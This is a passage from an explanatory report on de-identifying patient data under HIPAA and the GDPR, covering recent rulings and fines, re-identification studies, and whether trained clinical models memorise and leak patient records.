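The date rule covers admissions, discharges, deaths and laboratory tests. Patients aged 90 and over go into a single age group, and the hospital must remove years that would reveal their age. If a patient born in 1910 received care in 2010, HHS would have the hospital record her year of birth as "on or before 1920".

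Parts of identifiers also count as identifiers, so a dataset that includes patients' initials fails. A dataset also fails if it includes codes that the hospital computed from record numbers without a secret key. If the record numbers have eight digits, a recipient could compute the codes for all 100 million possible numbers and look up the matches. The hospital may instead assign random codes and keep the table that links them to patients, as long as it doesn't disclose the table or use the codes for anything else.

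The last item on the list covers any other characteristic that uniquely identifies a person, such as the occupation "current President of State University". Doctors' names may stay in the data.

Safe Harbor's second condition is that the hospital has no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from the remaining data. HHS interprets this as clear and direct knowledge. A hospital would have it if newspapers had covered a patient who gave birth to an unusually large number of children, or if the recipient had said that it could identify people. Having read studies on re-identification does not count as actual knowledge. This keeps the test simple, but a hospital that never checks whether its patients stand out is less likely to acquire such knowledge than one that does.

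### What Safe Harbor costs a model

The sepsis model learns from the order and timing of events. A lactate level of 2.5 means something different when it has risen from 1.2 over four hours than when it has fallen from 4.0. If the hospital can release only the year of each reading, the order of readings within that year is lost.

The obvious remedy is to replace dates with intervals, such as "seven hours after admission". Intervals contain no calendar date and are not on the list. However, HHS says the forbidden elements include any information "more specific than the year of an event", so there is some doubt about whether intervals measured in hours are allowed.

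Even with intervals, the team has no calendar dates, so it can't see that influenza fills the wards every January or that the group changed its antibiotic protocol in June. It also can't train a model on data from January to September and test it on data from October to December, which is a good way to check whether the model will work on future patients. The single category for ages 90 and over hides age differences within a population at high risk of sepsis, and without record numbers the company can't link the charts to a death register itself.

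### Expert Determination

Alternatively, an expert can determine that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) gives no numerical threshold for this risk and does not require the expert to hold a particular degree, though OCR may examine the expert's training and experience.

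Experts typically consider three properties of each data field:

- **Replicability:** A birth date stays the same for life, while a blood glucose level changes from test to test.
- **Availability:** Birth dates appear in public registers next to names. Laboratory results rarely leave the health system.
- **Distinguishability:** Year of birth, sex and a three-digit ZIP code are together unique for an estimated 0.04% of Americans. Full birth date, sex and a five-digit ZIP code are unique for more than half.

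To put a name to a unique record, an attacker needs a source that contains names and a way to match it to the record. The expert therefore estimates how many patients are unique in the whole population as well as in the dataset. If a dataset contains one 25-year-old man from a region and the expert cannot find out how many 25-year-old men live there, the cautious assumption is that he is the only one.

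If the risk is too high, the expert can suppress values, make them less precise or replace them with slightly different ones, and then measure again. A common target is k-anonymity, meaning that each record shares its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. HHS illustrates k = 2 with four invented patients:

| Original record | 2-anonymous version |
|---|---|
| 15, male, 00000, diabetes | Under 30, 0000*, diabetes |
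| 21, female, 00001, influenza | Under 30, 0000*, influenza |
| 36, male, 10000, broken arm | Over 30, 1000*, broken arm |
| 91, female, 10001, acid reflux | Over 30, 1000*, acid reflux |

HHS sets no general value for k. The method also does not hide a diagnosis shared by everyone in a group. If both patients under 30 in the table had diabetes, anyone who knew that a neighbour under 30 was included would learn his diagnosis without knowing which row was his.

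Expert determination suits the sepsis project better than Safe Harbor. The expert could let the group shift all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the intervals between them. HHS notes that the minutes between drug doses may be unique to a patient, but that few people have access to records they could match those intervals against. The sepsis company may have such access. If its support engineers can see the live hospital system, they might match the coded charts to named patients, and the expert has to take that into account.

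Using an expert adds a fee and a delay, and the result is tied to particular circumstances. A finding about one recipient may not hold for another, and many experts put an expiry date on their findings because new data sources keep appearing. HHS accepts that data de-identified by either method carry a very small but "not zero" risk of identification.

### Removing identifiers from notes and images

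Safe Harbor applies to nurses' notes as well as to tables. Software that removes identifiers from notes is measured by its recall, the share of real identifiers it finds, and its precision, the share of removed passages that really were identifiers. Low recall exposes patients because identifiers remain in the notes. When precision is low, the software also deletes drug names and diagnoses that it mistakes for people or places, which damages the training data.

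Language models have considerably improved recall, the share of identifiers a tool finds. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) compares tools on notes about children with cancer. Two older kinds of tool found 76% and 80% of identifiers. Sonnet 4.6, the language model with the best balance of recall and precision, found 96.0% at 88.3% precision. Another language model found 98.3% but produced 2,264 false alarms, compared with Sonnet's 679.

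*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) tested software that removes identifiers from notes and runs on a hospital's own machines, so the notes need not leave the building. On nursing notes containing 889 identifiers, the most thorough version found 98.9% of them, but its precision was about 54%, so almost half of what it removed was harmless text. A more selective version found 96.5% at 83.2% precision.

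A high average score can hide poor detection of one type of identifier. In *SHIELD* (2026), a test on 1,381 varied notes, the best two of four language models averaged 90% across all types of identifier, but none of the four found more than 66% of locations. Results also differ between tools of the same kind. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, which covers 3,650 British records, found that the best system approached clinicians' accuracy, while smaller language models often removed too much or invented text.

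If the notes of each of the sepsis project's 400,000 patients contained ten identifiers, software with 98.9% recall would miss 44,000 of them. Safe Harbor does not allow even a small percentage of names to be missed. An expert can take the remaining risk into account, and can reduce it by having the software replace each identifier it finds with a realistic invented one. A reader who sees "Mrs Keller" then can't tell whether the name is real or invented.

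Medical images carry identifiers in the file's header, in text printed on the picture, and in the picture itself. Software handles the first two well. In the *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (2025), which used real scans with invented identifiers added, the ten teams that finished made between 97.91% and 99.93% of the required changes correctly.

Head scans are hard to de-identify because software can rebuild a face from them. Schwarz and colleagues (2019) photographed 84 volunteers who had had brain scans and used ordinary face-recognition software to match the photographs to faces rebuilt from the scans. The software ranked the right person first for 83% of the volunteers. Hospitals can blur or replace the face in a scan, though this may remove anatomy that a model needs.

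### Pseudonymisation and the GDPR's test

Under the GDPR, pseudonymisation means processing data so that nobody can attribute them to a person without additional information, which the organisation keeps separately and protects. In the sepsis project, the group would replace each record number with a random code and keep the table of codes on a system that the engineers cannot access. This reduces the harm from a leak and helps to meet Articles 25, 32 and 89. But the group can still identify every patient, so the GDPR still applies to it in full.

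Data are anonymous only if they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. A person can be identified without a name. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), it is enough to distinguish them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. For example, if many people on a street are wearing black suits and several are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both, that combination identifies them.

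The test takes into account the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Following the CJEU's case law, means do not count if identification would be impossible, would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or would break the law, so that the real likelihood is insignificant. The EDPB adds several qualifications:

- A legal ban counts for less if there is concrete evidence that people ignore it or that nobody enforces it.
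- A promise in a contract is not a legal ban, and can only supplement technical protection.
- An organisation should not rely on its own lack of any motive to identify people, since motives change and identification can happen by accident.
- Means include those of others, for example a specialist whom the recipient could easily hire.

### *EDPS v SRB*

In September 2025 the CJEU ruled on whether coded data are personal for a recipient who does not have the key. The case involved the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, which handled the resolution of Banco Popular Español in 2017. The SRB invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. According to datenschutz-notizen, it had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back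 to the people who commented.

Several of those affected complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed with them. The EU's General Court annulled his decision in 2023, and he appealed. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) contains three main findings:

1. Comments that express a personal opinion relate to the person who wrote them, without any further analysis of their content, purpose or effect.
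2. Pseudonymised data are not personal data in all cases and for everyone. Pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying people so effectively that, for the recipient, they are not identifiable.
3. The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the controller's position when it collects the data. The SRB could identify the authors, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whatever Deloitte could do.

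Under the second finding, the same file can be personal data for one holder and not for another. The hospital group can look up code 48213 in its table and find a patient's name. If a research institute has the file but not the table, and has no other realistic way to identify the patient, the file may be anonymous for the institute. The Court did not find that Deloitte's copy was anonymous. It set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back (EUR-Lex, *Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

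The judgment is of limited help to the sepsis company. If the company trains the model on the group's behalf, the EDPB would assess from the group's position whether the data are personal, so the company would still have all the duties of a processor. If the company acts independently, the group must still tell patients that the company will receive their data. And if the company could pass the file to someone who can identify patients, the data may be personal for the company as well.

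After the judgment, IQVIA, a large health-data company, argued in France that its data were anonymous. Its two databases covered tens of millions of people, with data from about 14,000 pharmacies and several thousand doctors. According to CNIL's *Health data* (2026), the French authority disagreed because each patient had a unique identifier that made it possible to follow their care, the records were very detailed, and someone could combine them with public information. The CNIL also pointed out that IQVIA had earlier applied for permission to process the same data as personal data. It fined the company €5 million in May 2026 for several breaches.

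### The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation

The EDPB adopted its draft anonymisation guidelines on 7 July 2026, and the consultation closed on 30 October. The guidelines are meant to update a 2014 opinion and may still change before the board adopts a final version.

The draft lets an organisation assess anonymity in two ways. Under the contextual approach, it considers what each party that might receive the data could realistically do to identify a patient. This follows the legal test closely, but the organisation may overlook a party's abilities and wrongly conclude that the data are anonymous. Under the simplified approach, it asks whether anybody could identify a patient with any information or resources. Data that pass this test are safe to treat as anonymous, but those that fail may still be anonymous for a particular recipient. The organisation can therefore start with the simplified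 approach and turn to the contextual one if it finds a problem.

Both approaches use the same three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** The data contain no unique combination of values that relates to one person. A table with only one 84-year-old man who had both sepsis and an amputation fails.
- **No Linkage:** Nobody can connect a record with other information about the same person. The EDPB thinks that readings of a changeable bodily state may pass if many patients have similar values, provided that demographic details do not give the patient away.
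- **No Inference:** Nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is both specific, meaning about a single identifiable person, and meaningful. A meaningful conclusion could affect her rights or interests, and depends on her own data rather than on general knowledge.

The third criterion has to distinguish learning about a patient from learning about medicine. The EDPB suggests producing the output twice, once with a person's record in the original data and once without it. Suppose a table shows that high lactate and low blood pressure often precede sepsis. A doctor can apply this to a new patient, and the conclusion would be the same if any one patient had been left out, so the table meets the criterion. The table would fail if it let a reader conclude that Mrs Keller had sepsis, and that conclusion disappeared without her record.

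Data that pass all three tests are anonymous. If data fail one, the organisation must check whether the isolated or linked records allow someone to single out a person. This second step matters most for training data, because a chart with hundreds of hourly readings is always unique. The sepsis records would therefore fail No Record Isolation however carefully the group removed names.

One of the draft's examples shows how much the analysis depends on judgement. A research institute holds a well-protected table with patients' sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. It accepts that the table might leak, but leaves people who know the patients out of its analysis because it considers them extremely unlikely to receive the leaked data. That may be reasonable for one stolen copy, but it is hard to defend if the thief publishes the table, since a patient's neighbours can then download it.

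The draft is stricter than HIPAA about small numbers of identifiable patients. If one person in a dataset remains identifiable, the organisation must treat the whole dataset as containing personal data, unless it handles that person's data separately from the rest. The group would therefore have to find its rarest cases and remove them or make their data less precise. Data that were anonymous for the institute may also become personal if someone steals the table of codes, and the breach-notification duties may then apply.

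### Anonymising needs a legal basis

A record is personal data until it is anonymous, so anonymising it is processing that needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception. The EDPB presumes that the basis and exception for the earlier processing also cover anonymisation if it is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes. A hospital that anonymises ward statistics to manage those wards should therefore have no difficulty, but a hospital that anonymises 400,000 charts so that a company can build a product has a new purpose and must justify it.

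The hospital must also tell patients that it will use their data to produce anonymous data. The EDPB warns controllers not to use words such as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people remain identifiable. HIPAA is more permissive here, since a covered entity may use PHI to create de-identified data without authorisation or a review board's approval.

### The IQVIA decision in Italy

On 23 September 2026 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined IQVIA's Italian subsidiary €7 million over a database on about a million patients of 800 general practitioners. *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the doctors all used the same practice software, and that an add-on commissioned by IQVIA extracted and transmitted patient records. In return, IQVIA paid for the doctors' software subscriptions. Pharmaceutical companies commissioned studies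 based on the database, and IQVIA delivered the results as aggregated reports.

IQVIA maintained that the data were anonymous. According to the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, the Garante found that each patient had a persistent identifier that made it possible to follow the patient over time. The records also contained year of birth, sex, diagnoses, symptoms, prescriptions, examinations, vaccinations and location data. Together, these details could be used to single out patients by reasonably available means. The database also contained directly identifying information on about 3,370 people.

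A rough calculation shows why removing names was not enough:

- Patients per practice: 1,000,000 ÷ 800 = 1,250
- Combinations of birth year and sex: 90 × 2 = 180
- Patients per combination in one practice: 1,250 ÷ 180 ≈ 6.9
- Of these, patients with a diagnosis that 2% of people have: 6.9 × 0.02 ≈ 0.14

If a colleague knows a woman's practice, year of birth and diagnosis, there is a nearly 90% chance that no other patient matches. He could then read everything else in her record, including prescriptions she has never mentioned. The calculation assumes that patients are spread evenly over practices, ages and sexes, that the diagnosis is equally common at every age, and that the colleague can tell which practice a record came from. Without the practice, about 111 patients would match. But two further diagnoses of the same rarity, if independent of the first, would reduce the expected number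 of matches to 0.04, and the persistent identifier links all of a patient's diagnoses.

Since the data were personal, IQVIA had to comply with the GDPR in full. The Garante found that the company lacked a suitable legal basis, adequate security and an impact assessment, and had not informed patients adequately or set appropriate retention periods. Rijo reports that the Garante treated IQVIA as the controller from the moment the data left a doctor's computer, because the company had paid for the extraction software and written its instructions.

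IQVIA has 120 days to comply if it wants to continue, and may still challenge the decision in court. Alternatively, the doctors can anonymise the data independently, with safeguards that the Garante specified. A company that designs a data pipeline may therefore be responsible for the data even before the names are removed.

### Passing Safe Harbor and failing the GDPR's test

Suppose the American hospital group sends a table to a company in Munich, which puts it on a public website for other researchers. Each row has a random code, a year of birth, the patient's sex, a three-digit ZIP area and every diagnosis with its year. The table contains none of the 18 identifiers, and the group does not know of any patient whom someone could recognise from it. The table therefore meets the Safe Harbor standard, and the Privacy Rule no longer restricts it.

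The company is established in the EU, so it has to apply the GDPR's test itself. In a ZIP area with 25,000 residents, about 139 people share a given birth year and sex. If 2% of people have one condition, 2% have another, and the two are independent, the expected number of those 139 with both is about 0.06. A neighbour who knows a woman's age and both conditions will probably find only her record, and can then read about her depression.

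The table fails all three of the EDPB's criteria, and because it is public, the assessment must include the means neighbours and employers could use to identify people in it. For the company, the table is personal data about health. The company could drop the ZIP areas, group the birth years and keep only the diagnoses that matter for sepsis. It would also have a stronger case that the data are anonymous if it let a few researchers use the table under strict controls instead of publishing it.

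### How often re-identification succeeds

The best-known re-identification attacks used data that would not have passed Safe Harbor. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, bought a file of hospital stays that Washington State sold for $50. It had no names but included five-digit ZIP codes. She collected 81 newspaper reports of people who had gone to hospital after accidents and similar events, and matched 35 of the reports (43%) to one record each.

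Attacks on data that meet HIPAA's standard have usually been much less successful. Benitez and Malin (2010), in *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA Privacy Rule*, used census data to estimate that between 0.01% and 0.25% of a state's population are unique on their demographic details alone under Safe Harbor, compared with 10% to 60% for limited data sets. In a test for the US government, Kwok and Lafky (2011) tried to match about 15,000 de-identified hospital records with a commercial database of named people and correctly identified two patients, or 0.013%. At that rate, an attacker would identify about 53 of the sepsis project's 400,000.

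Defenders of de-identification rely on such results. *A systematic review of re-identification attacks on health data* (El Emam and colleagues, 2011) found 14 published attacks, which identified about a quarter of the records on average. Only two of the 14 attacks used data de-identified to existing standards, and only one of those two, by Kwok and Lafky, involved health records. Defenders argue that frightening headlines come from attacks on poorly de-identified data, and that these headlines discourage hospitals from sharing records that could save lives.

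The reply is fair, but it rests on few tests. Criminals and data brokers do not publish their successful re-identifications, and both reassuring studies matched demographic details, not long medical histories. By contrast, in a later experiment in 2017, Sweeney and colleagues redacted data from a small California environmental health study to the Safe Harbor standard and still named a quarter of the participants. They used property records and knew from publications which communities the study covered.

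The evidence therefore supports Safe Harbor for simple tables with a few fields per patient. It provides little information about training sets with thousands of values per patient, and most of it predates AI agents that can search and combine public sources at low cost. The EDPB expects such agents to reduce the time and cost of identification further. A hospital that wants to rely on de-identification for a detailed dataset should have someone try to re-identify patients in it before release.

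### The Digital Omnibus and the definition of personal data

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would write the second finding of *EDPS v SRB* into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if someone else can. The proposal would also let the Commission adopt rules on when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain recipients.

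One sentence of the proposal would go further than the Court by providing that data do not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify people. As the EDPB reads the case law, a likely transfer to such a recipient makes the data personal for the sender too. Under the new sentence, the Munich company could argue that the GDPR did not apply to it when it published its table, because only the neighbours could recognise anyone.

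In their joint opinion on the Omnibus, the EDPB and the EDPS urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, which they said would narrow the concept of personal data well beyond the judgment. The Council's first draft left the new definition out. The change would give companies that receive coded records a clear rule, but patients would lose protection when a careful holder passes their data to a careless one. The current definition applies until Parliament and the Council agree on another.

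## Whether a trained model still contains patient data

The sepsis group's trained model is a file of perhaps several million numbers, with no visible names or charts. If those numbers still contain personal data or PHI, most of the rules that covered the records also cover the file. The group then needs a legal ground to send it to another hospital, and may have to find a way to erase one patient from it. If the numbers contain neither, the group can publish the file. Whether they do depends on the kind of model, how the engineers trained it and what an attacker can extract from it.

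### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

Training adjusts a model's parameters until its predictions fit the training data. Ideally, the parameters capture only patterns that many patients share, such as the rise in lactate that often precedes sepsis. A model that memorises also captures details of individual patients. Suppose a single nurse's note in the training data reads "Mrs Keller, bitten by her neighbour's parrot, now feverish". A language model has memorised the note if it gives "parrot" an unusually high probability after "Mrs Keller, bitten by her neighbour's", even if nobody ever enters those words.

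Extraction means getting such details out of the model. If a colleague who knows only that Mrs Keller was in hospital types her name, and the model continues with the parrot and the fever, he has learned something about her health.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. For example, he enters Mrs Keller's chart into the sepsis model, which predicts her outcome with 99% confidence, compared with about 80% for similar patients. The gap suggests that the engineers trained on her chart. If the training data came from a general hospital, this reveals little more than where she was a patient, but if it came only from an HIV clinic, it would reveal her diagnosis.

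Some simple models contain patient records. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, predicts by looking up the most similar past patients, so its file includes their data, and sending the file to another hospital also sends those records.

### Experiments on clinical language models

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) ran an early test on hospital notes in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* BERT is a language model that learns by filling in missing words. The team used MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified hospital records, and replaced the removed names with randomly chosen ones. They then retrained BERT on about 1.2 million notes from 27,906 patients and tried to recover the patients' diagnoses from the model.

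In the simplest attack, the team gave the model a sentence with a patient's name and a blank for the condition. It scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a condition the patient has ranks above one she does not have. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The basic model scored 0.614 on diagnosis codes, while ranking conditions by how common they were, without using the model, scored 0.926. On conditions that software had found in the notes, even a model trained only on sentences that paired names with conditions scored 0.784, against 0.933 for the same baseline. The team also could not tell which names had appeared in training (0.508).

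A more advanced attack gave less conclusive results. Lehman and colleagues generated 500,000 passages from each of three models and searched them for patients' names. When a passage from the basic clinical model named a patient, it also mentioned one of that patient's true conditions 23.5% of the time, compared with 12.2% for an ordinary BERT not trained on the notes. They could not say whether the higher rate came from memory of individual patients or general knowledge of which conditions were common.

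The study's reassuring result covers one older type of model and one style of notes. Only 0.3% of the sentences contained a patient's surname, and BERT is not designed to generate text. The team warned that larger models and models that generate text might leak more, and advised researchers to release only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

Later work supports the warning. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li and colleagues (2025) tested generative models after further training on medical texts, medical exam questions and more than 13,000 inpatient records from a Connecticut health system. They found memorisation in all three settings, and more of it than earlier studies had reported for general language models. Some of the memorised content was useful, such as accurately recalled clinical guidelines, but some was sensitive patient information.

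### Experiments on health-record and imaging models

The sepsis model works mainly with structured data, so a closer comparison is *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025). The study tested EHRMamba2, which takes a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests, and predicts the codes that follow. Its training data, MIMIC-IV, are available to researchers, so the team could compare the model's output with the real records.

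The team gave the model different amounts of a patient's history, removed any codes directly related to a sensitive condition, and had the model generate many possible continuations. The team flagged a patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

| Sensitive diagnosis | AUC from age alone | AUC from first 50 codes | Flags from 50 codes | Flags that were correct | Affected patients found |
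|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.548 | 0.742 | 23 | 41% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 0.622 | 0.751 | 162 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Mental health | 0.604 | 0.724 | 202 | 72% | 11.4% |

Age alone produced no flags, so an attacker needs to know a good deal about a patient before the model reveals more. Even then, it misses most cases.

A correct flag does not prove memorisation, because a good model should predict diagnoses from relevant evidence. The model predicted HIV for one flagged patient with a very low count of CD8 immune cells, which is common in people with HIV, and a doctor might have suspected the same. Another prompt described only a 48-year-old with a history of falls who went to the emergency department and soon left. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations, although nothing in the prompt clearly suggested it.

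Tonekaboni and colleagues tested whether a prediction came from one patient's data or a general pattern by changing details such as the patient's age and running the model again. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model may have memorized that patient's data. If the prediction stays much the same for people of similar ages, as it did for a patient with hepatitis C, a general pattern is more likely. The results need careful interpretation because age affects the risk of many diseases.

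Membership inference largely failed. The team scored 10,000 records, some from the training data and some not, using up to 1,024 codes from each. Records from the training data scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

An attack's average accuracy can hide a few badly exposed people. Suppose an attack identifies 10 patients with certainty and guesses at random for the other 9,990. Its overall accuracy is 50.05%, which looks like failure, yet 10 people have lost their privacy. A hospital should also check the attack's highest scores one by one.

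Models that generate medical images can reproduce the patient scans they were trained on. Developers often propose using such models to share artificial scans instead of real ones. Dar and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data*, trained image generators on several collections of scans. The generators memorised about 37% of the patient data, and about 69% of the artificial scans were copies of real patients' scans. Larger datasets and smaller models reduced the copying, while training for too long increased it. A model that only classifies scans does not produce images, so it gives an attacker much less information to use.

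### The patients most exposed

Patients with rare conditions are most at risk. If one person in 100,000 has a disease, the sepsis dataset contains about four such patients, and whatever the model learns about the disease comes from the three in the training portion. A rare diagnosis code also makes a patient easier for an attacker to recognise.

Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted their model with a patient's age and a diagnosis or procedure code that occurred only once in the training data. Two of these codes, for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, led to high scores for a sensitive condition. Both codes already point to the condition the team was looking for, so the scores may reflect ordinary association rather than memorized patient data. When the model generated records freely, it produced rare codes less often than they occurred in the real data, which gives patients with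 those codes some protection.

Patients over 85 are another small group, making up about 5% of the MIMIC data. Patients with long stays may also be exposed, because staff often copy text from one day's note to the next and the same sentence then appears dozens of times in the training data. Removing duplicates before training is an easy remedy.

### When the EDPB considers a model anonymous

The main European guidance is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, which the board adopted on 17 December 2024 at the request of the Irish data protection authority. Under the opinion, a model that developers designed to provide information about people in its training data is never anonymous. Any other model may still hold personal data "absorbed" in its parameters, so authorities have to judge case by case whether it is anonymous.

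For a model to be anonymous, two likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data:

- that someone extracts personal data about her directly from the model;
- that someone obtains such data through queries, on purpose or by accident.

As in the general anonymity test, the assessment covers all means that the controller or anybody else is reasonably likely to use. It must consider unauthorised people, such as someone who steals the model. The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". Because the test applies to each person in the training data, a good average score on membership inference is not enough.

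The sepsis group would have to document its case. The EDPB suggests that authorities look at several kinds of evidence:

- **Data:** whether the group removed unnecessary personal data before training, and why it did not use anonymous data.
- **Training method:** whether it limited overfitting, which is an excessively close fit to the training data, and whether it used a technique such as differential privacy.
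- **Attacks:** who tested the model, when and how, and whether membership inference, extraction and reconstruction failed.
- **Size:** the ratio of training data to parameters. With 300 fields for each of 320,000 patients, the group trains on 96 million values. A model with a billion parameters has far more room to store them than one with a million.

Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attack used in that test. If the authority can't confirm that the measures worked, it may find that the group has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. A model that stays on a hospital server, where only employees can query it, may need less testing than one that anybody can download.

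Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* points out that the opinion excludes special-category data. This gap is important for hospitals because any patient data retained in a clinical model are health data. Whoever uses a model that retains them presumably needs an Article 9 exception as well as a legal basis.

The board's test may also be stricter than the courts require. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Identifiability, as a Data Risk*, observes that the CJEU has focused on the expected uses of data and has not expressly stressed unintended recipients. The CJEU has since held, in *EDPS v SRB*, that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another. A hospital that receives only the sepsis model could argue that the model's parameters are not personal data in its hands, especially if it has no access to the training records.

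### The argument that weights are not personal data

The best-known case against the board's view is *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), which the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information published five months before the board's opinion. It argues that storing a large language model does not involve processing personal data.

One argument is that the model stores only numbers, called weights, that describe how fragments of text tend to follow each other. Software creates these fragments before training, splitting the name "Mia Müller", for example, into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The commissioner contrasts the fragments with vehicle numbers and IP addresses, which are meant to identify a particular thing or person. The weights also differ from encrypted text, because no key turns them back into the complete training data.

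The commissioner's other argument concerns attacks. The commissioner accepts that researchers have made some fine-tuned models reproduce training data, but doubts that this makes the weights personal data. An attacker needs expertise, time and usually the original training data to tell whether an output is reproduced or made up. German law may also prohibit some attacks. Such attacks could therefore fall outside the means reasonably likely to be used to identify a person.

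On this view, people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. An organisation could also lawfully use a model that its developer had trained unlawfully.

The argument about fragments is weak. The EDPB notes that information can relate to a person even when encoded in a form that only software can read. If typing a name reliably produces that person's diagnosis, it hardly matters that the model stored the name in four pieces. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that models which memorise personal data remain subject to data protection law.

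The argument about effort is stronger, but it doesn't apply well to a hospital. The sepsis group still has the training data, so it can check any output against the original chart. The commissioner was also writing only about large language models, and the reasoning about word fragments does not obviously apply to a model trained on heart rates.

The commissioner reportedly abandoned this position at a hearing before the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, which a consumer organisation had asked in May 2025 to stop Meta from training on users' public posts. Pesch's *AI hot mess* bases this account on conversations with two people who were present. The court refused to stop the training the day after the hearing, but whether a company may train a model is a separate question from whether the finished weights are personal data.

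German courts have since rejected a similar argument in copyright cases. In November 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics encoded in a model's parameters are copies if simple prompts can retrieve them largely intact, even if they take the form of probabilities (Osborne Clarke). In July 2026 a Munich court again found infringing copies inside a model, in a case against the music generator Suno. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) reports that this judgment is not final and that an appeal in the first case was pending. The High Court in London, however, held in a case against Stability AI that a model is not an "infringing copy" (The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*).

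These rulings are only indirectly relevant to patients. Copyright infringement depends on whether a work has been copied, while the GDPR applies if information relates to an identifiable person. Famous lyrics also appear on thousands of web pages, so a model is much more likely to memorise them than a patient note that occurs once.

Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI, considers that complete anonymisation of AI models is "generally not reliably possible", according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. The BfDI then consulted companies, researchers and public bodies about language models. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026) report in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* that, of 30 respondents, a sixth considered such models always anonymous, a sixth considered them never anonymous, and two thirds wanted to weigh the risk in each case. The case-by-case approach is closest to the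 EDPB's opinion, and the experiments on clinical models support it, because the risk differs greatly between a small sepsis classifier and an image generator.

### If the training was unlawful

Suppose that the company trained the sepsis model without a valid legal basis. Whether anyone may go on using it depends on what the model retains and who uses it. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

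| Situation | Consequence for later use |
|---|---|
| The company uses the model, which still contains personal data | The authority decides case by case. The unlawful start counts against the company if it relies on legitimate interest |
| A hospital buys the model, which still contains personal data | The hospital must have made an appropriate check that the training was lawful |
| The company made the model anonymous before anyone used it | The GDPR does not apply to the model itself, so the earlier violation should not affect its use |

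A hospital should check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has already found a violation. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but this declaration is not conclusive. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?*, examining how someone else trained a model takes considerable effort. A hospital can shift some of that work to the seller by demanding the impact assessment and attack tests before signing the contract.

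The authority can still act against a company that trains a model unlawfully and later fixes the problem, as in the last row of the table. It may fine the company, order it to erase the unlawfully used data or, if proportionate, order it to erase the model. Once the hospital feeds its current patients' data into the model, the GDPR applies to that use in any case.

### HIPAA and model weights

HIPAA has no rule specifically for trained models, but HHS addressed them in the explanatory text of its January 2025 proposal to revise the Security Rule. According to Brown (2025), in *AI in Health Care*, HIPAA would protect ePHI in training data, prediction models and algorithm data that a covered entity or business associate maintains for its covered functions. Organisations would have to include AI in their risk analysis and consider how much ePHI a system uses, what it discloses and who receives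 its output.

HHS's proposal is not in force, but the Security Rule may already govern ePHI in training data and algorithms. National Law Review reports that HHS "clarifies" this, whereas Brown writes that the proposed rule "would establish" it. National Law Review's reading is more plausible, since the current rule covers all ePHI that these organisations hold, in whatever form. On either reading, the harder question is when a file of parameters contains ePHI.

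Whether the sepsis checkpoint contains PHI matters more once the weights leave the hospital. If it does, sending it to the company for the company's own use is a disclosure that HIPAA must permit. Accepting payment for it could be a prohibited sale, and the hospital could have to notify patients if a copy is stolen. If the checkpoint contains no PHI, these rules don't apply, and HIPAA does not stop the company from selling the model to anyone.

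HIPAA's two tests for de-identification are hard to apply to model weights. None of Safe Harbor's 18 identifiers is visible in a list of parameters, but a language model that completes patients' names clearly contains some. Expert determination is easier to apply because an expert can attack the model and estimate the risk that a recipient could identify someone. The group can avoid most of the uncertainty by de-identifying the records before training, since the Privacy Rule does not restrict the use of de-identified data. Otherwise, it should treat the weights as PHI until an expert determines that the risk of identification is very small.

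### Differential privacy

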